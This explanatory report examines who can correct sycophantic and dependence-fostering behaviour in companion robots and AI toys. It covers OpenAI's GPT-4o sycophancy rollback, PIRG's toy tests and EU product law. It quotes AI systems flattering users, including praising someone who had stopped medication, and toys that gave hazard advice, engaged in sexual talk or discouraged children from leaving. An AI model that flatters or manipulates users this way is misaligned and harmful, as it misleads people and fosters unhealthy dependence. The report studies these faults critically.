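# Who can correct harmful companion behaviour in robots that run open-weight models

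## Companion robots, open-weight models and the behaviour at issue

A companion robot is a physical device, such as a plush toy or desktop robot, that talks with a person as a friend or partner would. Its words come from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Such models are prone to sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. A companion can also foster emotional dependence, which is reliance on it for comfort that the user finds hard to give up or that displaces other support.

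Suppose a woman tells her companion that she has stopped answering her sister's calls, and it replies that she was right to and that her sister never understood her anyway. If the companion is a toy whose model runs on a company's servers, the toy company could rewrite the instructions that go with every conversation, or the company that trained the model could replace it. Either change could reach every toy of that kind by the next morning without the woman doing anything. If the companion is a desktop robot whose model is a file on her own laptop, she can swap the file that night, but nobody else can. The company that trained the model may publish a better version, but her robot won't use it until she downloads it.

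### Weights, fine-tuning and compression

A language model consists mostly of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts billions of them until the model predicts text well. Further training then shapes how it answers, including how polite it is, how long its answers are and how readily it disagrees. A tendency to flatter the user is spread across the weights, so a programmer cannot delete it like a faulty line of code. The usual way to remove it from the weights is more training.

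The model developer is the organisation that trained and released the model. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download, run and alter the weights. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are two families of open-weight models often used in robots that people run at home. People mostly get these models from a model hub, a website such as Hugging Face that offers both models and versions altered by other people.

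People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Training a neutral assistant on sample conversations in the voice of a doting partner makes it more doting, while examples of polite disagreement make it less so. Many people who fine-tune a model leave the original file unchanged and train an adapter, a small extra file that loads on top of it.

Models may also have to be compressed to fit on home computers. A weight normally takes up 16 bits, so a model with four billion weights needs about 8 gigabytes of memory. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces that to about 2. Larger models need far more room. Hugging Face's *NVIDIA brings agents to life with DGX Spark and Reachy Mini* puts the disk space for one reasoning model at about 65 gigabytes. Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini in the wild*, a collection of owners' posts, includes one from Mihai Chiorean,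 who ran a compressed Gemma 4 on a 16-gigabyte computer in his robot's base so that his children could talk to it in private. On his own 500-question test, the 4-bit version got one fewer answer right than the 16-bit version, which suggests that compression barely affected accuracy, but the test did not measure flattery. Chiorean has also been experimenting with an adapter. A model made from another by fine-tuning, merging or compression is a derivative, so his children are talking to a derivative that he put together himself.

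### Four layers that can change separately

The weights are only one of four possible sources of a companion's manner, but they can produce sycophancy on their own. Developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. A model trained this way may call a poor business plan brilliant even under neutral instructions.

A robot's behaviour depends on the model's system prompt as well as its weights. The system prompt is the standing written instructions that tell the model which character to play and what to avoid. Andres Marafioti (2026), who leads multimodal research at Hugging Face, recounts in *Reachy Mini* how he showed a conference audience a robot with a lobster-themed personality that worked lobster jokes into its description of his trousers. A few sentences of prompt are enough to create a character like that, or one that begs its owner not to go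 to bed yet. The voice software that Hugging Face built for its robots accepts new instructions even mid-conversation, according to Marafioti, Mahla and colleagues (2026), in *Hugging Voice*.

The software also keeps a stored memory of notes about the user, which it feeds back to the model in later conversations. Caixin's *In Depth* (2026), a report on China's AI toys, describes a zodiac-themed companion that remembers conversations and adapts its replies to the owner's star sign. It is aimed at people aged 18 to 35, many of whom live alone. A fault can remain in stored memory after the model is repaired or replaced. If the notes on the woman with the sister record that the sister is jealous of her, a new and better-behaved model will be given that note too.

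The last layer is the app or firmware, the ordinary software that runs the microphone and motors and controls when the robot starts a conversation. This software can keep an owner engaged without using the language model. Caixin mentions an electronic dog that needs "feeding" and falls ill, and a pet that falls ill when neglected gives its owner a reason to come back every day. One owner of a Reachy Mini, a desktop robot, programmed it to lower its antennas once it is certain to lose a board game. It would be easy to program the robot to do the same when someone says "goodbye".

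The US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG), a consumer organisation, tested AI toys in 2025 and reported that two of them at times discouraged testers from leaving (reprinted in FlowingData, 2025). A parent who hears such a reply cannot tell which layer produced it, whether the weights, the prompt or a script in the app. The source matters for correction, meaning any change that reduces harmful behaviour in a robot already in use, because new weights will not remove a recorded plea that the app plays.

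### Three arrangements

Who can correct harmful behaviour depends on where the model runs and who supplies it. The relevant parties are the model developer, the device maker (the company that sells the robot, whichever model it uses) and the owner (the person who has the robot at home). Three arrangements cover most cases.

1. **Hosted model.** The model runs on a company's servers and the robot reaches it over the internet. The device maker normally controls the prompt, and whoever runs the servers controls the weights. One change reaches every robot.
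2. **Local model updated by the device maker.** The model runs on the robot or on a computer the owner controls, and the device maker sends out new versions with its other software. A correction arrives if the robot is online and the owner accepts it.
3. **Local model run by the owner.** The owner picks the model, writes the prompt, and decides whether either of them ever changes.

The update path is the series of steps that takes a correction from whoever makes it to the robot. It becomes longer and less certain further down this list.

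Open-weight models can run on a company's servers as well as on the robot itself. In spring 2026, the standard conversation service for Reachy Mini used Qwen 3.5 27B, which anyone can download, but the service ran on Hugging Face's servers, so the company could replace the model for every robot that relied on it. The first robots had used OpenAI's hosted voice model, which cost Hugging Face $15,000 in a single month with only 2,000 units shipped. The company then built its own system to save money, and the robots changed conversational models within months without any owner having to choose a new one.

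One robot can also combine these arrangements, because its conversation software is a chain of programs: one detects speech, a second turns it into text, the language model writes a reply, and a last program speaks the reply aloud. Papp (2026), in *Reachy Mini Desktop Robot Gets All-local, Conversational AI*, points out that an owner could keep most of the chain at home and still send the text to a large commercial model. For sycophancy, only the language model's location matters. The robot's other software is updated separately. Hugging Face's *Reachy Mini documentation* tells owners to press "Check for updates" and then "Update now", so those updates depend on the owner. Since September 2026, though, new apps for the robot have been web apps, which Pollen Robotics' *Reachy Mini blog* describes as "always up to date". An owner may therefore have weights that nobody else can change and an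 app that its publisher can change at any time.

### The market in 2026

Reachy Mini comes from Pollen Robotics, a French firm that Hugging Face acquired in 2025, so the owner of the largest model hub now also makes devices. The robot is 28 centimetres tall and has a camera, four microphones, a speaker and two motorised antennas. It comes as a kit that most buyers can assemble in about two hours. Pollen Robotics' *Buy Reachy Mini* calls it a companion robot and lists a $399 version that needs the buyer's computer and a $499 version with a battery and a small computer of its own. The design is open source, so anyone may alter and redistribute the software, and may copy the hardware for non-commercial use.

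On 25 November 2026 Pollen announced that there would soon be about 14,000 Reachy Minis "in the wild". That is a respectable number for a robot, as Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Axios (*Hugging Face debuts "Microduck," a $399 robot*, 2026) that the best-selling robots to date had sold around 20,000 units. In July, Marafioti and colleagues counted 9,000 robots shipped and 15,000 hours of conversation a month, or roughly 100 minutes a month per robot shipped. That is not much for a device people might come to depend on, though a few owners could still be talking to theirs every evening.

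Hobbyists build an unknown number of additional robots. Varshil Gandhi, an engineer, redesigned Reachy Mini around generic parts and published the plans in November 2026. His version costs about $93 to build, and no company needs to sell or register it.

Chatbot toys sell in much larger numbers. BubblePal, a talking pendant that gives a voice to cartoon characters, had sold more than 250,000 units by the time of Caixin's report. Fuzozo, a plush toy priced at 399 yuan (about $56), sold about 100,000 in most of 2025, and its maker was aiming for a million in 2026, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Yicai's *China's Booming AI Toy Industry Faces Shakeout Soon, Experts Predict* reported that China's industry ministry valued the country's AI toy market at 24.6 billion yuan in 2024 and expected 29 billion ($4.1 billion) in 2025. The ministry's total presumably includes many products besides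 talking companions, because 29 billion yuan would buy more than 70 million toys at Fuzozo's price, and Fuzozo, a category leader, sold only about 100,000. Caixin also found that buyers often lose interest once the novelty wears off, which is bad for toymakers but somewhat reassuring for people worried about dependence.

Most companion devices on sale today use hosted models. Caixin describes AI toys as so dependent on cloud servers that exporters struggle with the cost of mobile data abroad and have to rely on foreign models. In the United States, PIRG found more than 20 toys that ran on OpenAI's models, da Costa reported in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. There are signs of change, as one Chinese toy rabbit has what Caixin calls a hybrid model embedded inside it.

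In practice, even Reachy Mini is mostly a hosted product. Official instructions for running the whole conversation at home became available only in May 2026. Marafioti, Mahla and Frere (2026), in *Reachy Mini talks with an open realtime voice*, describe their own voice system as the one in production "across the whole fleet", with local running as an option. Many owners lack a computer that could run the whole conversation locally. Geerling (2026), in *Testing Reachy Mini*, priced the robot and a desktop computer built for AI work at $4,448.99 together, although the smaller models now run on an ordinary recent laptop.

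No one seems to have published a count of companions that run local models, but sales figures give an upper limit for three products. If all 14,000 Reachy Minis ran a local model, they would make up only about 4 per cent of the combined sales of Reachy Mini, BubblePal and Fuzozo. The true share is surely lower. So robots that only their owners can correct, which are the hard case, make up a small share for now. That share could grow quickly, since the software is free and the models that fit on a laptop keep improving.

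### Four answers

There are four main views on who should have the power to correct these robots. One favours the model developer, whose training put the behaviour into the weights and who can fix it there for everyone. Another favours the device maker, which chose the model, wrote the character and took the customer's money. A third favours the owner, who bought the robot and has to live with it; "A robot you cannot open is a robot you do not really own," as Pollen Robotics puts it. The fourth favours the shops, app stores, model hubs and regulators that control sale and distribution, because nobody can recall a file from a private computer, but these groups can act before the robot or the model reaches a home.

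## The case for the company that trains the model

One practical argument for the model developer is that it already has the data, computers and staff needed to retrain a flattering model. A device maker can restrain the model with a stricter prompt, and an owner can switch models, but a fix by the developer can benefit every product built on the model.

In one version of this view, companion models stay on servers, where the developer can repair them at any time. In the other, developers may publish weights but must first find and train out the flattery, because nobody can take a release back. The best evidence for keeping models hosted is from April 2025, when OpenAI made ChatGPT much more flattering and reversed the change within days.

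### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains how the company makes these updates. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Some signals reward correctness or safety, and others reward answers that users like. The model's character depends on how much weight each signal gets.

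The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

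Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that mostly covered malicious users and topics such as suicide. Expert staff talked to the model at length, in what they called "vibe checks". OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users and compared their ratings and usage with everyone else's. The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the model. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines for its models forbid it. OpenAI launched the update even though some of the expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

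In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on the longer account, the software developer Willison (2025) considers the decision to trust the numbers over the testers the biggest mistake. This seems right, because measuring whether users like a model is a poor way to find a fault that makes them like it.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon posted strange replies, several of which appear in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). ChatGPT praised a plan to sell excrement on a stick. When a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, it answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." After an hour of conversation with another user, it reportedly insisted that the user was a divine messenger.

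OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend and decided by Sunday that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The first repair came about two days after the rollout finished, and the full one about four days after. None of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users at the time had to install anything to receive either repair.

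OpenAI also changed how it approves updates. It said that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to the checks before launch;
- treat faults of personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the ratings look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some versions early;
- announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

These are sensible promises, but three months later Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for outsiders to verify them.

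### What the rollback shows about hosting

The rollback worked because OpenAI still had a better version of the model. If a companion has flattered people since its first day, its developer has no better version to restore and would have to train one. Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford researcher whom Georgetown Law cites, said that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to training than a quick fix. The speed of the April 2025 rollback is therefore a fair guide only to how fast a developer can undo a bad update.

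The company that runs the servers is also not always the developer. Hugging Face could have replaced the Qwen model behind Reachy Mini's standard service without asking Alibaba, which trained it. Hosting gives a developer power only when it hosts the model itself, as OpenAI does with its own models. It can then cut off a device maker entirely, as OpenAI did with the toymaker FoloToy in 2025.

An obvious objection is that hosting also delivered the harmful change. Hundreds of millions of people got a more flattering ChatGPT within two days without choosing it, while a model file on a laptop stayed the same. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists fewer single points of failure among the benefits of open weights. A host can also take away a model that people want to keep, as OpenAI did when it later retired GPT-4o.

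The objection is correct, but a bad update to a hosted model does harm only until the company notices and reverses it, which in this case took days. A flattering model on a private computer can keep flattering for as long as the computer works. Hosting is therefore the safer choice against sycophancy, provided that the company notices the fault and wants to fix it.

OpenAI noticed GPT-4o's sycophancy because the change was sudden and some replies were absurd enough to share. Georgetown Law reports that experts have warned that later sycophancy may be more skilful and harder to detect. If GPT-4o had become slightly more agreeable with each of five updates, perhaps no one would have raised the alarm.

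Whether a company wants to fix the fault depends partly on money. People come back to products that please them, and OpenAI looks at usage patterns as well as ratings when it tests new versions. A companion company has an even stronger motive to leave the fault in place, since a lonely customer who talks every evening is likely to keep paying. In April 2025 public embarrassment outweighed any such motive at OpenAI. Emotional dependence may not cause the same embarrassment, because dependent users are often satisfied and have no reason to complain publicly.

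Developers of open-weight models are under less of this pressure. They earn nothing from an extra hour of conversation with a robot that runs their model at home, and they can't see that it happened. But they compete for approval. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen was the top open-weight model on Chatbot Arena in August 2025. That ranking depends on which of two answers people prefer, so it can reward flattery much as a thumbs-up button does.

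### Correcting a model before its release

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts that release with the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could return ChatGPT to an earlier model, but it could not reverse the release of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also concludes that, for open weights in general, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies".

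Suppose OpenAI had published the weights of the April version of GPT-4o. By Sunday night, people who had downloaded them would have been running the model on their own machines with their own system prompts. OpenAI could not have changed those prompts or the downloaded weights. It would also have known less about the problem, since a developer cannot monitor conversations on other people's computers.

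Those who accept open release therefore want the developer to correct harmful behaviour before releasing the model. A developer can test for sycophancy, and Georgetown Law points to public sets of test questions for this. If the model does badly, the developer can train it further, for example on conversations in which the assistant disagrees politely. Later training by someone else may weaken the correction, but most owners never retrain a model, and they would at least start with a better one.

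Another method, filtering harmful material out of the training data, looks less promising for this fault. It can work well for dangerous knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which filtering protected a model against harmful fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues conclude from current studies that filtering builds durable protection when it removes whole fields of science, and not when it targets simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Flattery seems closer to toxicity than to a field such as virology. A developer can leave out virology textbooks, but people agree with and compliment each other in almost every kind of text a model learns from.

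A developer can also release a model in stages, offering it only from its own servers at first, watching how people use it, and publishing the weights once the worst faults are gone. This works fairly well for sycophancy. GPT-4o's sycophancy became obvious within about two days of full rollout, so even a few weeks of hosted use could catch a similar fault before the weights are published. The trial has to be large or measure the right thing, though, because OpenAI's small trial before launch found only that people liked the model. A few weeks are also probably too short to reveal emotional dependence, which may take months to develop.

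### What a developer can do after release

After releasing the weights, a developer still has four options: publish a new version, issue a warning, withdraw the file or enforce the licence. All of them work better on people who have not yet downloaded the model.

**A new version** does the most good. It reaches new users, who usually take the latest model, and everyone who relies on a host that switches to it. But when owners run the model at home, its developer "cannot guarantee that updates will be adopted by users" (*International AI Safety Report 2026*). If they run a derivative, a fix takes more steps to reach them. Mihai Chiorean's children talk to a compressed version of Gemma 4, so a fix by Google would help them only after someone had compressed the new model and Chiorean had installed it. If he had also trained an adapter for the old weights, he would need to test the adapter on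 the new ones and perhaps retrain it.

A developer can post a warning on the model's download page within minutes. The warning reaches people who visit that page, but those who downloaded the file last year have little reason to return, and the developer cannot identify them from a download count. A device maker whose staff follow such notices is more likely to see the warning than a parent with a robot at home.

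**Withdrawing the file** stops new downloads from the developer's own page. Model hubs can also remove other copies that they host, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though determined people can still find a copy elsewhere. Research on open-weight risk mostly concerns such determined people, including those seeking help with weapons. The typical owner of a flattering robot isn't trying to evade anyone and would probably take whichever model the hub offers first. Withdrawal may therefore work better against sycophancy than against weapons misuse, at least for future owners, but it doesn't change robots that already have the file.

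**The licence** is the developer's legal means of control. Some developers attach conditions to their weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives Meta's Llama models as an example of restrictive terms. A developer could forbid companion products that discourage users from leaving, and then threaten to sue a toy company that ignored the rule. The threat would carry weight because a company is easy to find, has a product on sale and has money to lose. It would not be sensible to enforce the same rule against a person at home over flattery, because the developer would have to find out what a private robot says and then sue its owner.

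The developer also has to include any restriction on manipulation in the licence from the start. Apache 2.0, a common open-source licence, grants its permissions irrevocably to anyone who keeps to its terms, and none of those terms concern manipulation. The developer can put stricter terms on the next version, but people may keep using the old one.

### What the EU's AI Act requires of developers

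Law could make developers do some of this work. The European Union's AI Act places duties on "providers" of general-purpose AI models, who develop a model, or have one developed, and put it on the EU market under their own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a language model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. That amount of computation is typical for a model with about a billion weights, so the four-billion-weight models that people run in desktop robots would usually qualify.

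The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and gave companies more time to meet its rules on high-risk systems, but the law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models.

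The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended to July 2026, lists four main duties. A provider must:

1. keep technical documentation, including test results, for the authorities;
2. give information about the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it;
3. have a policy for complying with copyright law;
4. publish a summary of the training data.

None of these duties requires a developer to correct a model that flatters people. A developer that tested for sycophancy would have to record the results, but the article does not require that test. The second duty could still help a device maker, who might learn from the documentation that a model is a poor choice for a companion.

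Many open-weight developers are exempt from the first two duties. The exemption applies if a provider publishes the weights, the model's architecture and information on its use under a free and open-source licence. The licence must allow anyone to use, modify and distribute the model, and the Commission adds that the provider must not charge money for it. A developer whose licence banned manipulative companions would be restricting use, and might lose the exemption.

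The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a class for the most powerful models. Their providers must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, and must report serious incidents along with possible corrective measures. These duties come closest to a duty of correction. The Act presumes that a model belongs in the class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can add others. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each word fragment in the data, so a four-billion-weight model would reach the threshold only after about 400 trillion fragments, far more than developers are known to use. Small models that fit on a laptop are therefore almost certainly outside the class, though the large hosted models behind many toys may well be in it.

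The Commission's formal powers appear stronger. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, it may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. But a provider can withdraw only the copies that it controls, however large the fine. EU lawmakers acknowledged a similar problem in the recitals of the July amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026), which discuss AI systems that produce intimate images without consent. When people get round the safeguards on such a system, its provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable for its method of distribution, "such as open-source releases". The passage does not cover flattery or emotional dependence.

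Enforcement has just begun. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. The office has also opened a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other people's models. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes an approach that relies mainly on technical discussions with companies.

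A developer that repairs its own model does not take on a new set of duties. The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that later fine-tuning by the original provider counts as part of the same model. Others who fine-tune it become providers only if they change it significantly. The Commission presumes a significant change when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the fine-tuner does not know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold for an ordinary model is a third of 10²³ operations, according to the law firm Freshfields. Even a fine-tuner who becomes a provider has to document only the changes. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority.

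Fine-tuning a companion takes far less computing power than that threshold. Suppose a hobbyist trains a four-billion-weight model on ten million word fragments of conversation with a doting partner, about 75 novels' worth of text. By the same rule of thumb, this takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, roughly 140,000 times fewer than the threshold. Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's manner has changed, and Technology's Legal Edge reports that fine-tuning on fairly small datasets has quickly and materially changed what open-weight models can do. The hobbyist could turn a polite assistant into a clinging partner and publish it for anyone to download without becoming a provider under the Commission's test.

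## The case for the company that sells the robot

A company that sells a toy with lead paint is responsible for it, even if another firm mixed the paint. Supporters of the product-safety view want the same rule for language models. The device maker chose the model and decided which customers the robot suited. It can also often change the robot after the sale, whereas a toymaker can't change the paint on a toy it has already sold.

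Pendley (2026), a trial lawyer who works on children's online safety, makes this case in *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday*. She warns that a bear a grandparent buys in November could be a substantially different product by February. If a toymaker switches AI suppliers, adds conversational abilities or changes its filters, she wants a new safety evaluation before the change reaches children. The toymaker would arrange and pay for the tests, with help from the model's supplier, and an independent evaluator would assess the significant changes. Lawyers in ordinary product cases try to reconstruct a product's condition when it left the maker, but the maker of a connected toy may keep control of it for years, and Pendley argues that this control should carry legal responsibilities.

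Another reason to look to the device maker is that model developers do little to check who builds on their models. The consumer group PIRG signed up with several AI companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc." Da Costa reports that most asked only for an email address, a credit card and a ticked box, and that only Anthropic asked whether minors would use the product. OpenAI's policies do require its business customers to keep minors safe, but this leaves most of that work to the toymaker.

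### How FoloToy repaired Kumma

In 2025, PIRG bought four AI toys, including Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy with a speaker zipped inside. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests of Kumma and two of the others. The fourth toy could not stay online long enough to test. The testers asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and religion, first in short exchanges and then in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. They included long conversations because a chatbot's safeguards often weaken as the talk goes on, a problem OpenAI has acknowledged.

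Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, though owners could pick other models on a web page. With GPT-4o, it told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches. With a model from the French company Mistral, it explained step by step how to strike a match, while adding that matches were for grown-ups. The worst responses came in long conversations with GPT-4o, when Kumma discussed sexual practices in detail and brought up some that the testers had not mentioned. The testers had steered it towards the subject, and they concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions.

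The other two toys, Curio's rocket Grok and a small wheeled robot called Miko 3, refused most such questions. Curio's privacy terms list OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so Grok may well have used a similar model. If it did, the difference came largely from what each toymaker built around the model, which supports the product-safety view.

PIRG published its report on 13 November 2025. OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. An OpenAI spokesperson told Gizmodo that the toymaker had violated its policies, which prohibit using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. FoloToy stopped selling all its toys and began a safety audit. Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reports that by 25 November the company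 was bringing them back after what it called "a full week of rigorous review".

FoloToy said it had deployed stronger safety rules through its cloud system, according to Futurism's *Bear Market*. If so, the rules should also have reached bears it had already sold. A traditional toymaker would have had to ask parents to return them.

It is less clear which model the bear used when it went back on sale. The Star's *AI teddy back on the market* (2025) reported that FoloToy's website credited a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Gizmodo found that the site described the toys as "powered by GPT-4o". Futurism found OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1 on the page where owners choose a model, which suggested that the suspension was already over. All three could be right, because the site may have changed during the week and owners had a choice of models. PIRG still had trouble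 identifying the model a year later, according to Pendley, and a parent would have had at least as much.

In November 2026 PIRG published tests of seven AI toys. Kumma had previously failed in long chats, but this time it cut off inappropriate conversations even in those, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). PIRG's results are samples, since the same toy can answer the same question differently on another day. Nobody outside the company can tell whether a new model or the new rules caused the improvement, but owners did not have to repair the toy themselves.

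FoloToy did not find the fault on its own, though. It acted after PIRG had published embarrassing transcripts and OpenAI had cut it off.

### Alilo's rabbit failed twice

Alilo, another toymaker, sells a plastic rabbit for children as young as three, with a chatbot that costs $4.99 a month. In 2025 the rabbit gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit answers. That December, a spokesperson told NBC News that Alilo was conducting "a rigorous and detailed review and verification process". After the 2026 tests, PIRG concluded that "whatever fix Alilo put in place has proven insufficient". The rabbit had again given explicit answers, along with advice on where to find bleach, knives and plastic bags, and its filters had become less reliable as the conversations continued.

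Alilo advertised the rabbit as running on GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. When Ars Technica asked about it in December 2025, OpenAI said it was investigating Alilo and whether the company's traffic was going through OpenAI's service. OpenAI apparently could not say at once whether the rabbit used its model. It had cut off FoloToy within a day, but a developer can do that only if it knows who its customer is.

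Both toymakers sold connected toys, heard about the fault from PIRG, and promised a thorough review, but only FoloToy's repair worked. Two companies are too few to show which outcome is typical, and the tests don't show what Alilo changed, if anything. They do show that a company's announcement of a review is weak evidence that the toy is fixed, so someone has to test it again. Pendley's proposal would have helped if the independent tests had covered long conversations.

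### Toys that did not want the child to leave

Sexual talk and instructions for finding knives are serious faults in a child's toy, but they have little to do with emotional dependence. PIRG separately assessed features that keep a child engaged, and the toys ranked differently on these. Kumma, which did worst on content in 2025, asked follow-up questions but did not try to stop testers from leaving. When a tester said goodbye, it replied, "That's ok. Remember, I'm here whenever you want to talk."

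Miko 3 and Grok, which had the stronger safeguards on content, were the two toys that sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. Grok responded to one goodbye with disappointment and suggested doing something fun together instead. Miko 3 told a tester, "I would feel very sad if you went away". When testers said they wanted to play with their friends, it sometimes started a nursery rhyme with a music video. Murray and colleagues could not tell whether the company intended this to win the child back. Miko 3 also gave children "gems" for each day of play, which they could exchange for stickers, and its screen suggested activities that required a $14.99 monthly subscription.

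A toymaker that fixed only the problems that made headlines would therefore have left these features alone. The features also came from different parts of the product. Miko's sadness probably came from the language model or its prompt, while the gems came from the app software. OpenAI or Google could retrain a model to accept a goodbye gracefully, but neither could remove the gems. The device maker can change all of these parts, which may be the best argument for making it responsible for correcting features that encourage emotional dependence.

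The company that sells the robot also has the most to lose, because longer play helps to sell subscriptions, and all three toymakers had a subscription or were planning one. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's media, tested Miko 3 and two other companions, Grem and Bondu. Its *AI Risk Assessment*, published in January 2026, reported features that create emotional attachment and rated the overall risk of AI toys "unacceptable".

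Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, reports PIRG's finding that by November Miko 3 had become less likely to protest when testers ended a conversation. Parents could also switch the chatbot off entirely. The drop in protests is the closest thing in PIRG's tests to a correction of behaviour that encourages dependence, but it is modest evidence. The company may have changed the model for some other reason, and a graceful goodbye is only one part of the problem. Testers can't check in a brief conversation whether a child has stopped inviting friends over.

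In 2025, PIRG assessed toys on inappropriate content, addictive design, privacy and parental controls. None of these categories covered sycophancy, so a toy could have praised everything the testers said without losing marks.

### EU law: the duty to fix a dangerous product

FoloToy and Alilo could largely decide for themselves what to repair. In the European Union, four laws limit that freedom or soon will. Between them, they require companies to fix dangerous products, supply security updates and pay for harm.

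The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer products where more specific laws leave gaps. Companies may sell only products that carry no more than minimal, acceptable risks in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. A maker must consider vulnerable users, such as children and older people, and functions that learn or change after the sale. If it has reason to believe a product is dangerous, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, warn customers and inform the authorities. In a recall, it must normally let customers choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. For a connected bear, new software could count as the repair.

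This duty is broad enough to reach some companion behaviour, because the regulation's preamble adopts the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. If a robot persuaded a widower to stop seeing his doctor, an authority could treat that as a danger to health and order a fix. A robot that overpraised his poems would surely count as safe under the regulation. Most of the worrying cases fall between these two, and the regulation contains no test for deciding when flattery becomes a health risk. It therefore requires a fix only once the maker or an authority has linked the behaviour to a danger, and evidence for that link is hard to collect.

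The EU has gone further for children's toys. The Toy Safety Regulation it adopted in 2025 expressly prohibits toys from endangering children's mental health or cognitive development. A toymaker will have to assess these risks before selling a talking bear. If the bear tells a four-year-old that it will be sad when she leaves, an inspector would have specific legal grounds to object. Of the four laws, this one comes closest to imposing a duty to correct behaviour that encourages dependence.

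But the regulation will not apply until 2030. The current toy rules, from 2009, predate chatbots and mostly concern physical, chemical and electrical hazards. The new rules also cover only products for play by children under 14. They would not cover the zodiac-themed companion for 18- to 35-year-olds that Caixin described, or a robot for lonely pensioners that said exactly what the bear says.

### The duty to supply security updates

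The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to keep them secure after the sale. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, but since September 2026 makers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. A maker must set a support period, normally at least five years, and provide free security updates throughout it. Where suitable, the product should install them automatically unless the owner opts out. The Act lists connected toys that talk as important products, which face stricter checks before sale.

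The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. The maker would therefore have to fix a flaw that let a stranger outside the home connect to a bear and speak to a child. The Act would not require a fix if the bear itself begged the child to stay, because the bear would be working as its maker had built it.

The Act may still help indirectly. Makers will have to build and staff a system that can deliver updates for years, and they could also use it to send a better prompt or model. A maker who already sends security patches every month would need little extra work to add a correction for flattery. But the Act also requires makers to separate security updates from updates that change functions, where this is technically feasible. An owner who likes a doting robot could then accept the security patches and decline an update that changes its personality.

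### The duty to pay for harm

The new Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A robot bear sold before then stays under the 1985 rules. Liability is strict, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but they do have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

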